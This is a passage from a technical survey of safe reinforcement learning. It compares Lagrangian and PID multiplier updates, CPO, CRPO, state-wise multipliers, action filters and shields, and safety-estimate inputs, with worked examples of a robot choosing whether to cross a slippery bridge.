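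λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the measured cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Because J_C is an average over all trips, this update can't detect the higher risk of each individual crossing.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

As with a fixed penalty, the combined advantage on the bridge changes sign at λ ≈ 20.5 whatever the crossing rate, so nothing moves the policy towards a 51% crossing rate.

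Suppose the agent finds the best policy for each new λ before updating λ again, with λ starting at 0 and η = 100. While the robot always crosses, each update adds 100 × 0.0475 = 4.75. λ rises to 4.75, 9.5, 14.25, 19 and then 23.75, at which point the robot stops crossing. The next update subtracts 5, so λ drops to 18.75 and the robot goes back to always crossing. From then on, it mostly alternates between always crossing and never crossing. Over a long run it crosses in about 51% of the rounds, so training as a whole meets the budget, but each individual policy either exceeds the budget or uses none of it.

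A policy that changes gradually oscillates more smoothly. When the crossing rate falls back to 51%, λ has just reached its peak, so the rate keeps falling. By the time λ has dropped to 20.5, the robot is crossing far too rarely. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier in simulated robots. They point out that the ordinary update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error.

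Setting λ to the exact minimizer of L at each step would be worse. L is linear in λ, so with the policy held fixed, the minimizer is at one end of the allowed range, either zero or the maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) calls this a bang-bang response. It replaces the linear objective with one whose best λ can lie between the ends, and finds that λ with a short numerical search.

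### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues borrow a standard remedy from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Let Δ = J_C − d be the current excess cost. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D),

where I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero, and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and with K_P = K_D = 0 the rule is the ordinary one.

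The integral term sets the long-run value of the weight λ. Without it, λ would drop to zero as soon as the cost met the budget, and the violations would return.

The proportional term reacts to the current excess. Suppose the budget is 5% and the robot's fall rate over three updates is 9.75%, 8% and 6%. The running sum keeps growing, from 0.0475 to 0.0775 to 0.0875, although the policy is already improving. The current excess shrinks from 0.0475 to 0.03 to 0.01, so the proportional term starts to ease the pressure before the fall rate reaches the budget. The ordinary rule behaves roughly like a frictionless pendulum, x″ = −ω²x, where x is the distance of the crossing rate from 51%. The proportional term adds friction, which changes the equation to x″ = −ω²x − bx′.

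The derivative term can push λ up before the policy exceeds the limit. If the fall rate rises from 2% to 4% but is still under the limit, the other two terms push λ down, while D is 0.02 and pushes it up. D is zero when the fall rate decreases, so it never slows an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole policy gradient by 1 + λ. Otherwise, a λ of 20 would make each update about 20 times as large as intended. With the division, λ = 20.5 gives reward a weight of about 5% and cost about 95%.

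They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Under the ordinary rule, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the overshoot and oscillation in the four environments they studied closely, over a wide range of K_I.

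Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but it lowered reward because λ then jumped between its extremes and interrupted learning. In one difficult task, agents with a proportional term reached combinations of high return and low total violation that the ordinary rule didn't reach at any setting. Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of controller to train their swerving car, and smooth the cost estimates first because small batches of data are noisy.

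### Methods without a running multiplier

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, uses the safety critic to forecast the cost of a new policy before adopting it. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that

maximises E[A_R(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

and that stays close to π_k. The states in both averages come from the current policy, and the actions come from the new one. CPO works out a fresh trade-off between reward and cost for each update, so it has no multiplier that can lag behind.

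The forecast is exact on the bridge. If the robot crosses on 40% of its trips, the current fall rate is 3.9%, and the constraint allows any new crossing rate up to 51%. The policy would stop there without overshooting. On longer tasks, a new policy also changes which states the robot visits, so the forecast holds only for small policy changes. The forecast also depends on the critic being right. Stooke and colleagues write that CPO guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update, and that it needs a time-consuming search for an acceptable step size.

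*CRPO* (2020) proposes a simpler method. At each update, the agent estimates the policy's cost. If the cost is within the limit, the agent takes a step that increases reward and ignores cost. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the cost that is over its limit and ignores reward. The robot at the fork would cross more and more often until its estimated fall rate passed 5%, then less often until the estimate dropped below 5%, and the cycle would repeat. Because the reward steps ignore risk, the step size determines how far the policy goes past the limit.

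The method has no multiplier to initialise or tune, handles several constraints, and doesn't need a safe policy to start from. *CRPO* reports better results than a Lagrangian method in its own experiments, and proves that the method converges to the best policy within the constraints.

### How the methods compare

Early evidence favoured the simplest option, Lagrangian methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in 2019 and compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms. Stooke and colleagues report that the Lagrangian versions did as well or better. Achiam, the lead author of CPO, recounts in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits and redirected his research, which led to the PID controller. Lagrangian methods have since come to dominate safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use a learned model of the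 environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025).

*Saute RL* (2022) did not reproduce the advantage of PID control, finding no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian agents even after considerable tuning. In one car-driving task, an agent with no constraint had an average cost of 19.9 per episode, compared with about 16.7 for CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian agent and 13.7 for the PID agent. The worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 53 for CPO, 51 for the ordinary Lagrangian agent and 48 for the PID agent, three or more times each agent's average. One would expect such uneven costs from methods that control only the average.

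Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger comparison on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and compared the best fixed value for each cost limit with the ordinary and PID updates. They used two cost limits per task and 10 random seeds, totaling 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. The table gives average return and cost on the four navigation tasks, with an asterisk marking costs above the limit.

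| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed λ: return / cost | Ordinary update: return / cost | PID update: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5* |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4* | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6* |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9* | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7* |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
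| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5* | 22.8 / 25.5* | 24.7 / 30.8* |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7* | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1* | 4.4 / 25.4* | 5.5 / 20.4 |

At the stricter limit, the ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit on all four tasks, while PID did so only on Circle. At the looser limit, PID stayed within the limit on three tasks. The ordinary update did so only on Circle, but it exceeded the limit only slightly on the other three. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently better.

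However, their PID settings make this a weak test of the full controller. They set K_D to zero and K_P to 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments. At 0.0001, an excess cost of 10 would raise λ by only 0.001 through the proportional term, which is negligible next to fixed weights of 0.1 to 10.

The results are more informative about the choice of budget. Raising it from 10 to 25 more than tripled the ordinary agent's return on Goal but made no real difference on Circle. Spoor and colleagues explain this with the curve of best achievable return against allowed cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly stricter budget greatly reduces the best achievable return. On the bridge, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 20.5, which is why a single λ corresponds to every budget between zero and 9.75%. An algorithm that looks good at one budget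 can therefore look poor at another on the same task, so a benchmark with one budget per task can give a misleading ranking.

Researchers are still trying to remove the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. Formally, the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The evidence for it so far comes only from simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that multipliers often oscillate in off-policy agents and adds a quadratic penalty on cost to steady them. Its agent met the safety threshold on every evaluation task.

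### A separate multiplier for each state

Even with a better controller, λ constrains only the average fall rate. Suppose half of the robot's trips start on a dry day, when the bridge carries no risk, and half on an icy day, when it carries the usual 9.75%. A robot that always crosses has an average fall rate of 4.9%, which is within the 5% budget, so λ falls to zero even though the fall rate on icy days is almost twice the budget.

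*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) instead applies the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy can meet it. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and a neural network λ(s) supplies them:

L = J_R − E[λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)],

where V_C(s) is the expected cost from state s. On dry days the multiplier would be zero. On icy days it would settle at 20.5, and the robot would cross on only 51% of those trips. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for training self-driving agents, includes a version of the method whose last layer always gives a positive output, since a multiplier can't be negative.

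V_C(s) still averages over the policy's own random choices, so this doesn't remove the coin toss at the fork. An operator who wants every crossing to stay below 5% must also apply the limit at the foot of the bridge, or require a policy that never randomises. If the robot is already at the foot and can't turn back, no policy meets the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* shows that the multiplier for such a state grows without bound. A very high multiplier can therefore indicate that no policy meets the limit from that state, but it also causes huge gradients in training.

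Multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. First, a neural network generalises, so raising the multiplier for a dangerous state also raises it for safe states nearby. Second, the training data changes as the policy changes, so the network can lose the penalty it learned for states that are still dangerous.

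The first of two changes is a quadratic penalty. Let F(s) be the predicted violation from state s, with a limit of zero. When F(s) exceeds this limit, the policy's loss includes λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)², so the effective weight on F is λ(s) + ρF(s). With λ = 2, ρ = 4 and F = 0.1, the weight rises from 2 to 2.4 before the multiplier network changes. The penalty acts much like the proportional term in a PID controller, a similarity Stooke and colleagues noted for a single multiplier. The algorithm raises ρ while violations remain large, up to a cap.

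The second change concerns how the network learns. Earlier methods pushed its parameters directly in the direction of the violation, which can change the multipliers by more or less than intended. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the value that each multiplier should have,

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and then fit the network to it by squared error, as in ordinary supervised learning.

They report better safety and return than earlier methods, with steadier training. They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly, and that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy. Neural network policies generally don't satisfy these assumptions.

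The practical version uses expected future cost for F, which is never negative, so the target is never below the current multiplier. If the safety critic overestimates the danger of a state early in training, the update itself cannot lower that state's multiplier after the critic improves. The zero limit also rules out a 5% budget, so this method would always choose the detour in the slippery bridge example.

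## Using the safety estimate to filter or replace actions

A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it, and it can run both during and after training. Constrained training alone changes which actions a policy tends to choose, but the robot will still take a dangerous action if the trained policy proposes one.

At each step, the policy proposes an action a in state s. The safety critic then computes Q(s, a), the predicted risk of taking that action and carrying on from there. The filter compares this number with a threshold ε. If the risk is no higher than ε, the robot executes the action. If it is higher, the filter has three main options:

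- It can draw more actions from the same policy and use one that passes.
- It can project the action, which means changing it as little as possible until it meets the safety condition.
- It can hand control to another policy that has learned to stay safe.

### SQRL

Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced, draws more actions from the same policy. Its safety critic predicts the discounted probability of failure. The filter gives zero probability to every action above the threshold and rescales the rest:

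π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at the fork the policy takes the bridge 60% of the time, takes the detour 30% of the time and waits 10% of the time. If only the bridge is above the threshold, the filtered policy takes the detour 75% of the time and waits 25%.

When actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint movements, SQRL can't check every option, so it samples a fixed number of actions. It discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold and picks one of the others, favouring those more likely under the original policy. (Conservative safety critics, a related method, also resample.) If every sample is above the threshold, SQRL executes the one with the lowest predicted risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

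SQRL trains the agent in two phases. In pre-training, the agent learns a policy and a safety critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slower version of the task. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task with the filter on. The policy's objective in this phase also includes a term ν(ε − Q(s, a)), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. SQRL therefore constrains training as well as filtering actions, and the policy gradually learns to propose actions that pass the filter.

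### Choosing a threshold for the bridge

With γ = 0.9, the critic's value for stepping onto the two-step bridge was 0.0835. A threshold of 0.05 therefore blocks the bridge on every trip. A 5% limit on the average risk across trips would allow some crossings, but the filter applies its threshold to each action separately, so it can't offset a risky crossing with safer trips.

With a threshold of ε = 0.09, the robot can cross the bridge on every trip, although the true risk of falling is 9.75%. If the unfiltered policy always prefers the bridge, the robot switches from never crossing to always crossing when ε reaches 0.0835. As with a fixed penalty, no threshold then produces an average fall rate of 5%.

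Srinivasan and colleagues used a stronger discount, with γ = 0.7 by default and 0.65 in their navigation task, and a default threshold of 0.1. On a bridge of n steps, each with a 5% chance of a fall, the exact discounted value is

0.05γ(1 − (0.95γ)ⁿ)/(1 − 0.95γ).

With γ = 0.7, the estimated risk of crossing a two-step bridge is only 0.058. For a seven-step bridge it is 0.098, which is low enough to pass the default threshold even though the true risk is 30%. With γ = 0.65, the estimate never exceeds 0.085, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow a bridge of any length.

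The threshold is therefore not a limit on the true probability of failure, even if the critic is exact. The designer has to tune it together with the discount factor. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both during pre-training, because trying different values on the target task would be unsafe.

### What SQRL's guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure of at most ε. The basic reason is that if the critic is exact for the filtered policy, every action that policy can take from the starting state has a discounted risk of at most ε. The policy's overall risk is an average of these risks, so it can't exceed ε either.

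The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic gives the exact discounted failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. The pre-training data covers the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
4. Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

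A neural network trained on limited data won't be exact. SQRL's critic can also become outdated because it learns during pre-training and isn't updated during fine-tuning, when the policy changes and, in one experiment, the robot's feet have 25% more friction than before. The practical version also computes the critic's labels with next actions from the unfiltered policy, so the critic estimates a slightly different quantity from the one in the proof.

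Full data coverage is just as hard to achieve, because fine-tuning is meant to teach the agent something new. A robot that learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second may have little or no experience of the positions and speeds it reaches at 0.4. The critic still outputs a number for these states, but nothing in its training data shows whether the number is right. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

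The assumption about failure probabilities doesn't hold on the bridge if ε is 0.09, because each step has only a 5% chance of a fall. If we ignore discounting, the assumption implies that the filter blocks every action with any immediate chance of failure. The proof therefore doesn't cover tasks with small risks, which are the main reason to use a threshold above zero.

The assumption that a safe action exists can also fail, for example when a car is already sliding towards a wall. Even when the assumption holds, the filter may reject every action. Suppose the robot is halfway across the bridge, where going forward and going back each carry a 5% risk, and ε is 0.04. Both actions have a 95% chance of leading to a safe state, so the assumption holds, but both have a critic value of 0.045. SQRL then has to use its fallback and execute an action above the threshold.

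### How SQRL performed

Because a trained network cannot provide the guarantee, the case for SQRL depends on its experiments, which used three simulated tasks. In the first, which closely resembles the bridge example, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer path around them. In the second, a four-legged robot pre-trained to run at 0.3 metres per second learns to run at 0.4. In the third, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, pre-trained to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, learns to rotate it by three eighths of a turn.

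On the navigation task, all the methods learned a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while it learned, with falls in about 1% of episodes. With SQRL, the four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning. It fell about three times as often with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, with the same pre-training but no safety critic. On cube rotation, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but soft actor-critic earned a higher return. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the filtered policy was too cautious on this task.

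In the navigation task, the agent took the long path around the lava when the threshold ε was 0.05, but went between the pits when it was 0.2, despite the noise in its movements. The threshold controlled how much risk the agent accepted, even though its value isn't a true failure probability.

These failure rates cover only fine-tuning. The critic first had to learn from failures in pre-training, which was as long as fine-tuning for the four-legged robot and twice as long for the hand. Those early failures are acceptable in a simulator but a serious problem if they damage a real machine. The soft actor-critic baseline lacks both the filter and the Lagrange multiplier term, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed by itself.

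### Handing control to a recovery policy

SQRL's fallback can choose only from actions that the task policy proposes. If a walking robot has learned to move fast, all the actions it samples may be fast steps, even when stopping or crouching would be safest. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) adds a second policy to provide these safer actions. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes Recovery RL as an extension of SQRL that learns a recovery policy along with the safety critic. The task policy can then be optimized for reward while the recovery policy chooses actions in dangerous situations.

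Srinivasan and colleagues cite two earlier methods that used a backup policy. In one from 2008, a learned safety function and a backup policy returned an industrial plant from a critical state to a safe one. In the other, from 2017, a reset policy brought a robot back to its starting conditions when a value function fell below a threshold. They argue that SQRL doesn't need an extra policy because it blocks dangerous actions before the robot reaches a dangerous state. That argument is weaker when something other than the robot's own actions causes the danger. For example, a gust of wind can push a robot into a dangerous state even if its last action was well chosen, and the robot then needs a way to recover.

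### Blending two actions

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replace the switch between policies with a mixture. Their instinct network takes the state and the policy's proposed action as inputs. It outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1, and the robot executes

m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action).

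At m = 1 the policy has full control, and at m = 0 the instinct network does.

Grbic and Risi first train a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. They then freeze it, add 24 hazard zones and train the instinct network with the reward

(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15,

where h is 1 in a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress towards the goal. Outside the hazards, the instinct network earns the most by leaving m at 1. If the robot makes progress through a hazard zone, the reward becomes strongly negative. The formula also has an unintended effect. If the robot enters a hazard while moving away from the goal, r is negative and the product is positive, so the instinct network gains from the violation.

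After this training, the instinct network is frozen and a new, randomly initialised policy learns a different task under its protection. On a button-pressing task, a simulated robot trained this way had a median of 608 collisions over roughly 64,500 training episodes, or about one per hundred. Two agents without an instinct network had far more collisions, even though one of them had already practised avoiding hazards. The protected robot moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward.

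The hazards looked the same to the robot's sensors in every task, which made transfer easier. The method also has no threshold that an operator can set, and a blend of two safe actions isn't always safe. For example, if the policy steers left around an obstacle straight ahead and the instinct network steers right, an equal mixture sends the robot into the obstacle. Grbic and Risi present continuous actions as an advantage over SQRL, whose masking they consider suitable for discrete actions. However, SQRL's experiments used continuous control, and sampled actions instead of listing them all.

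### A filter that works with any policy

Sue and colleagues aim for a filter that an operator can attach to any task policy. They divide states into three groups: unsafe states, safe states from which the agent can stay safe, and irrecoverable states, from which it will reach an unsafe state whatever it does.

Their safety critic learns from a special reward, and a high value now means safety. In each safe or irrecoverable state, the agent receives between 0 and 1, and more if it is further from the unsafe region. On entering the unsafe region at step t, it receives

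−1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

The factor γᵗ cancels the effect of discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a crash is unavoidable in 100 steps. A fixed penalty of 100 would count for only 36.6 at the start, while the rewards before the crash could add up to 63.4, so the starting state could have a positive value. With the growing penalty, the crash counts for 100 at the start no matter how far away it is, so the total is negative.

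An exact critic gives positive values to safe states and negative values to irrecoverable ones, so the natural threshold is zero. The agent executes the proposed action if its value is above the threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the agent in the safe region if it starts there, but their proof assumes an exact critic and a system without randomness.

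The filter was tested on a simulated car whose shortest path to the goal crossed a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over 10 training runs. Safety is the share of 100 episodes that ended without a violation.

| Method | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without constraints | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
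| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that were always safe, but its threshold was 67.38 instead of zero and came from a search over settings. Raising the threshold made the car safer but lowered its return. A threshold in these units doesn't correspond to a failure rate, so an operator can't derive it from an acceptable level of risk.

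The filter also worked with separately trained task policies. The car stayed safe in every episode with two of these policies and with one that chose actions at random, and in 98.8% of episodes with a third trained policy. These tests are better evidence that the filter can be reused than a test with a single policy, but the car and the forbidden circle were the same in every test.

Sue and colleagues then used the filter on a physical silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its metal coils. They wanted to keep the bend within 30 degrees, but their simulator had a typical error of about 15 degrees. The filter kept the limb within the limit during a scripted sequence of movements, but only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made it very conservative. They also warn of deadlocks, in which the robot may make no progress because the task policy keeps moving it toward the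 goal and the filter keeps moving it back.

### Projection in the policy or in the environment

Handing control to the safest available action can change the robot's behaviour more than necessary. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, a small correction to the left may be enough. Projection finds the smallest such correction:

minimise ‖ũ − u‖² subject to ũ being a safe action,

where u is the proposed action and ũ is the one the robot executes.

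The designer can have the learning algorithm treat this correction as part of the environment, so that the policy proposes u and learns only from what happens next, or as the last layer of the policy, so that training accounts for how a change in u would change ũ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements. Its safe sets are computed from models of each system rather than from a learned critic, but the effect on training depends on the projection itself.

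Both arrangements suffer from action aliasing, where several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. For example, if steering values up to 0.3 are safe, proposals of 0.4 and 0.9 both become 0.3, so they produce the same movement and reward.

If the projection is part of the environment, the reward critic scores the proposals. Every proposal above 0.3 is executed as 0.3, so an exact critic gives them all the same value, and a policy that proposes 0.9 gets no signal to steer less. If the projection is part of the policy, the reward critic scores only executed actions and can score 0.2 above 0.3. However, the policy's update multiplies the critic's gradient by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal, which is zero above 0.3, so the policy again learns nothing. When an action has several dimensions, only the component of the update perpendicular to the edge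 of the safe set disappears, and the policy can still learn to move along the edge.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value. For algorithms that use random policies and a critic that scores states, even the individual updates are identical. The choice matters for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. For these, the zero rate of change is exact when the projection is part of the policy. In the other arrangement, the learned reward critic is rarely perfectly flat, so its errors can give the policy a nonzero gradient.

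The experiments fit this explanation. With a deterministic policy, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four simulated tasks: balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and navigation. On the fourth, balancing a pendulum, putting the projection in the policy worked slightly better. Several training runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge.

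The usual remedy for the environment arrangement is to subtract w‖u − ũ‖² from the reward. With w = 1, a proposal of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.36 and a proposal of 0.4 lowers it by 0.01, so training pushes the policy towards the safe set. This brings back the problem of choosing a penalty weight, and large weights greatly reduced performance on the pendulum task.

When the projection is in the policy, the designer can add the same squared distance to the policy's loss. This term moves a proposal of 0.9 towards 0.3, but it is zero once the proposal reaches 0.3, so it can't move the policy further to 0.2. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, another network that predicts the total of future corrections and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set. The critic worked better on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, while the squared-distance loss worked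 better on navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.

With the better of these two remedies, putting the projection in the policy matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation time. Treating the projection as part of the environment is therefore the sensible starting point unless the higher return justifies the extra computation time.

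### A learned shield that looks further ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) builds a projection from a learned safety critic for walking robots, which may not fall until several steps after a bad foothold. The critic outputs a score h that rises with the predicted probability that the robot will stay up for the next H steps. It learns from recorded runs, with less weight on failures that came later in the H-step window.

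The shield limits how quickly this score may fall, instead of comparing it with a fixed threshold. The score for the next action must be at least

h − η(h − m),

where h is the previous score, m is a safety margin and η sets the permitted rate of decline. If h = 2, m = 1 and η = 0.2, the next score must be at least 1.8. If h has already fallen to 0.5, the next score must rise to at least 0.6.

Suppose the proposed action scores only 1.4 when 1.8 is required, so the shortfall is 0.4. The shield calculates the slope g of the score with respect to the action and moves the action in the direction that raises the score fastest:

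ũ = u + g × shortfall/(‖g‖² + σ²/β).

Here σ measures the disagreement within a group of critics, and β sets the penalty for leaving some of the shortfall uncorrected. For a one-dimensional action with g = 2 and σ = 0, the correction is 2 × 0.4/4 = 0.2, which raises the score by 0.4 if the slope stays constant. Because the formula gives the correction directly, the robot doesn't need to run an optimisation at every step.

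If the critics disagree enough that σ²/β = 4, the correction halves to 0.1. The shield intervenes less for a given shortfall when its critics disagree more. A smaller correction makes sense if the slope is unreliable, but unfamiliar situations are also where a robot may need the most protection. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by giving more weight to the pessimistic critics, which lowers the score and increases the shortfall.

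Training also penalises the squared distance between the policy's average action and the shielded action, so the policy learns to need fewer corrections. Markgraf and colleagues tested a similar distance loss, which brought the policy's proposed actions to the edge of the safe set but no further.

Ju and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned on flat ground. They added random errors to its actions, pushed it and placed it on uneven terrain. The ordinary policy soon failed as the action errors became more frequent. A shield based on a one-step safety condition helped, but the new method had the highest success rates overall and kept more of the return. The methods differ in their critic, shield and training loss all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

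In a separate test of different prediction windows, 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance between success and return. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered returns and sometimes success. Half a second is long enough to react to many stumbles, but too short to predict that a route will become impassable several seconds later.

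## Giving the policy the safety estimate as an input

The designer can also give the policy the safety estimate as an input alongside its sensor data. This alone doesn't block any action or add a penalty. If the robot at the fork receives an estimate of a 9.75% risk of a fall but has only reward to maximise, it will still cross. The designer therefore has to combine the extra input with a penalty, a budget or a filter.

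It isn't obvious that giving the policy the safety estimate should help, because the safety network computes it from the same state the policy already receives, and a large enough policy network could compute it itself. Any gain has to come from how the policy learns. One plausible source is that the estimate summarizes failures from many earlier runs, which the safety network was trained on.

### How SRPL builds the extra input

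*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) presents a version called SRPL, which attaches to existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Its safety network is a steps-to-cost network of the kind described earlier, which outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until the next cost.

After each episode, the agent labels the states it visited. If the episode contained no unsafe state, every state in it gets the label H, the safety horizon, which is 80 steps in the navigation tasks and 40 in the others. This label may be too high for states near the time limit, because the agent observed only a few of the H steps that would follow them.

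To keep the input short, the network groups the delays into bins of four steps, which makes 20 bins in the navigation tasks and 10 in the others. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each bin into a probability:

Sᵢ(s) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The loss for a state whose label falls in bin y is −log S_y(s). The policy acts on the augmented state {s, S(s)}, which is the original observation followed by the list of probabilities. If the observation is a camera image, the agent appends the list to the features that another network extracts from the image.

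At the foot of the two-step bridge, the correct first and last entries are 0.0975 and 0.9025. If the robot is ten steps away and certain to cross, the 0.0975 moves to the third entry, which covers steps 9 to 12. A single undiscounted probability of failure would be the same in both places, but the policy can also use the list to tell how soon failure could happen.

Mani and colleagues want the estimate to describe the state rather than the current policy. Driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, for example, is dangerous under any policy. They therefore also train the network on runs from earlier policies, and discard the oldest runs so that the estimate stays relevant. The estimate then depends less on the current policy, but it still depends on past behaviour. For instance, if recent policies turned back at the foot of the bridge on half of their visits, the first entry there would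 be about 0.049.

### Overcaution from early penalties

SRPL is meant to correct a specific fault. An agent fails often at the start of training, and heavy penalties for those failures can make it avoid whole regions of the task, including good routes that pass close to a danger. Mani and colleagues link this to primacy bias, the tendency of deep reinforcement learning agents to overfit to their first experiences. (Intrinsic Fear addressed the opposite fault, in which agents forget old dangers.)

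The effect appears when CPO, which forecasts the cost of each policy update, trains a simulated robotic hand to turn a pen. With tighter cost limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less of the task. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, it learned not to move at all. Resetting the agent's network during training is a known remedy for primacy bias, but a deep Q-network trained this way failed far more often and performed little better.

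The main demonstration uses Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The map had four versions, so that the agent couldn't memorise one route, and the agent received an image of the whole grid. An ordinary deep Q-network learned low values for every action everywhere. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended, avoiding the water but rarely reaching the goal. A second agent also received the distance from its cell to the nearest water. It learned low values for cells next to water and high values for cells three steps away, explored more of the island and found the best policy.

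The image already contained everything needed to calculate that distance, so the demonstration supports the idea that an explicit measure of danger helps learning even when it adds no information. But the second agent received the true distance, whereas a learned estimate is least accurate early in training, when few failures have happened and the overcaution sets in.

### Results with a learned estimate

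In the main experiments, Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost network from scratch alongside the policy. They added it to four on-policy algorithms: CPO, a PID Lagrangian method, *CRPO*'s alternating method, and Sauté RL, which gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. The tasks were the robotic hand, simulated driving in traffic, and two Safety Gym tasks with hazards to avoid, PointGoal1 (reach a goal) and PointButton1 (press the right buttons).

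Averaged over five training runs, every algorithm did better with SRPL on every measure, a total of 32 comparisons. For CPO on the hand task, the average return rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and the number of pens dropped during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. Both changes are large relative to the spread across runs of plain CPO, which was ±1,798 for return and ±363 for drops. On PointGoal1, SRPL mostly improved CPO's performance at a similar level of safety. The return rose from 6.25 ± 3.28 to 11.63 ± 2.28, while the cost rate fell only from 1.61 ± 0.12 to 1.49 ± 0.03 violations per hundred steps.

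Several other differences are smaller than the spread. With Sauté RL on PointButton1, the return rose from −1.45 ± 0.56 to −1.01 ± 0.61, which could easily be chance. On the driving task, plain CPO reached its destination in only about 9% of episodes, so the baseline there had barely learned to drive.

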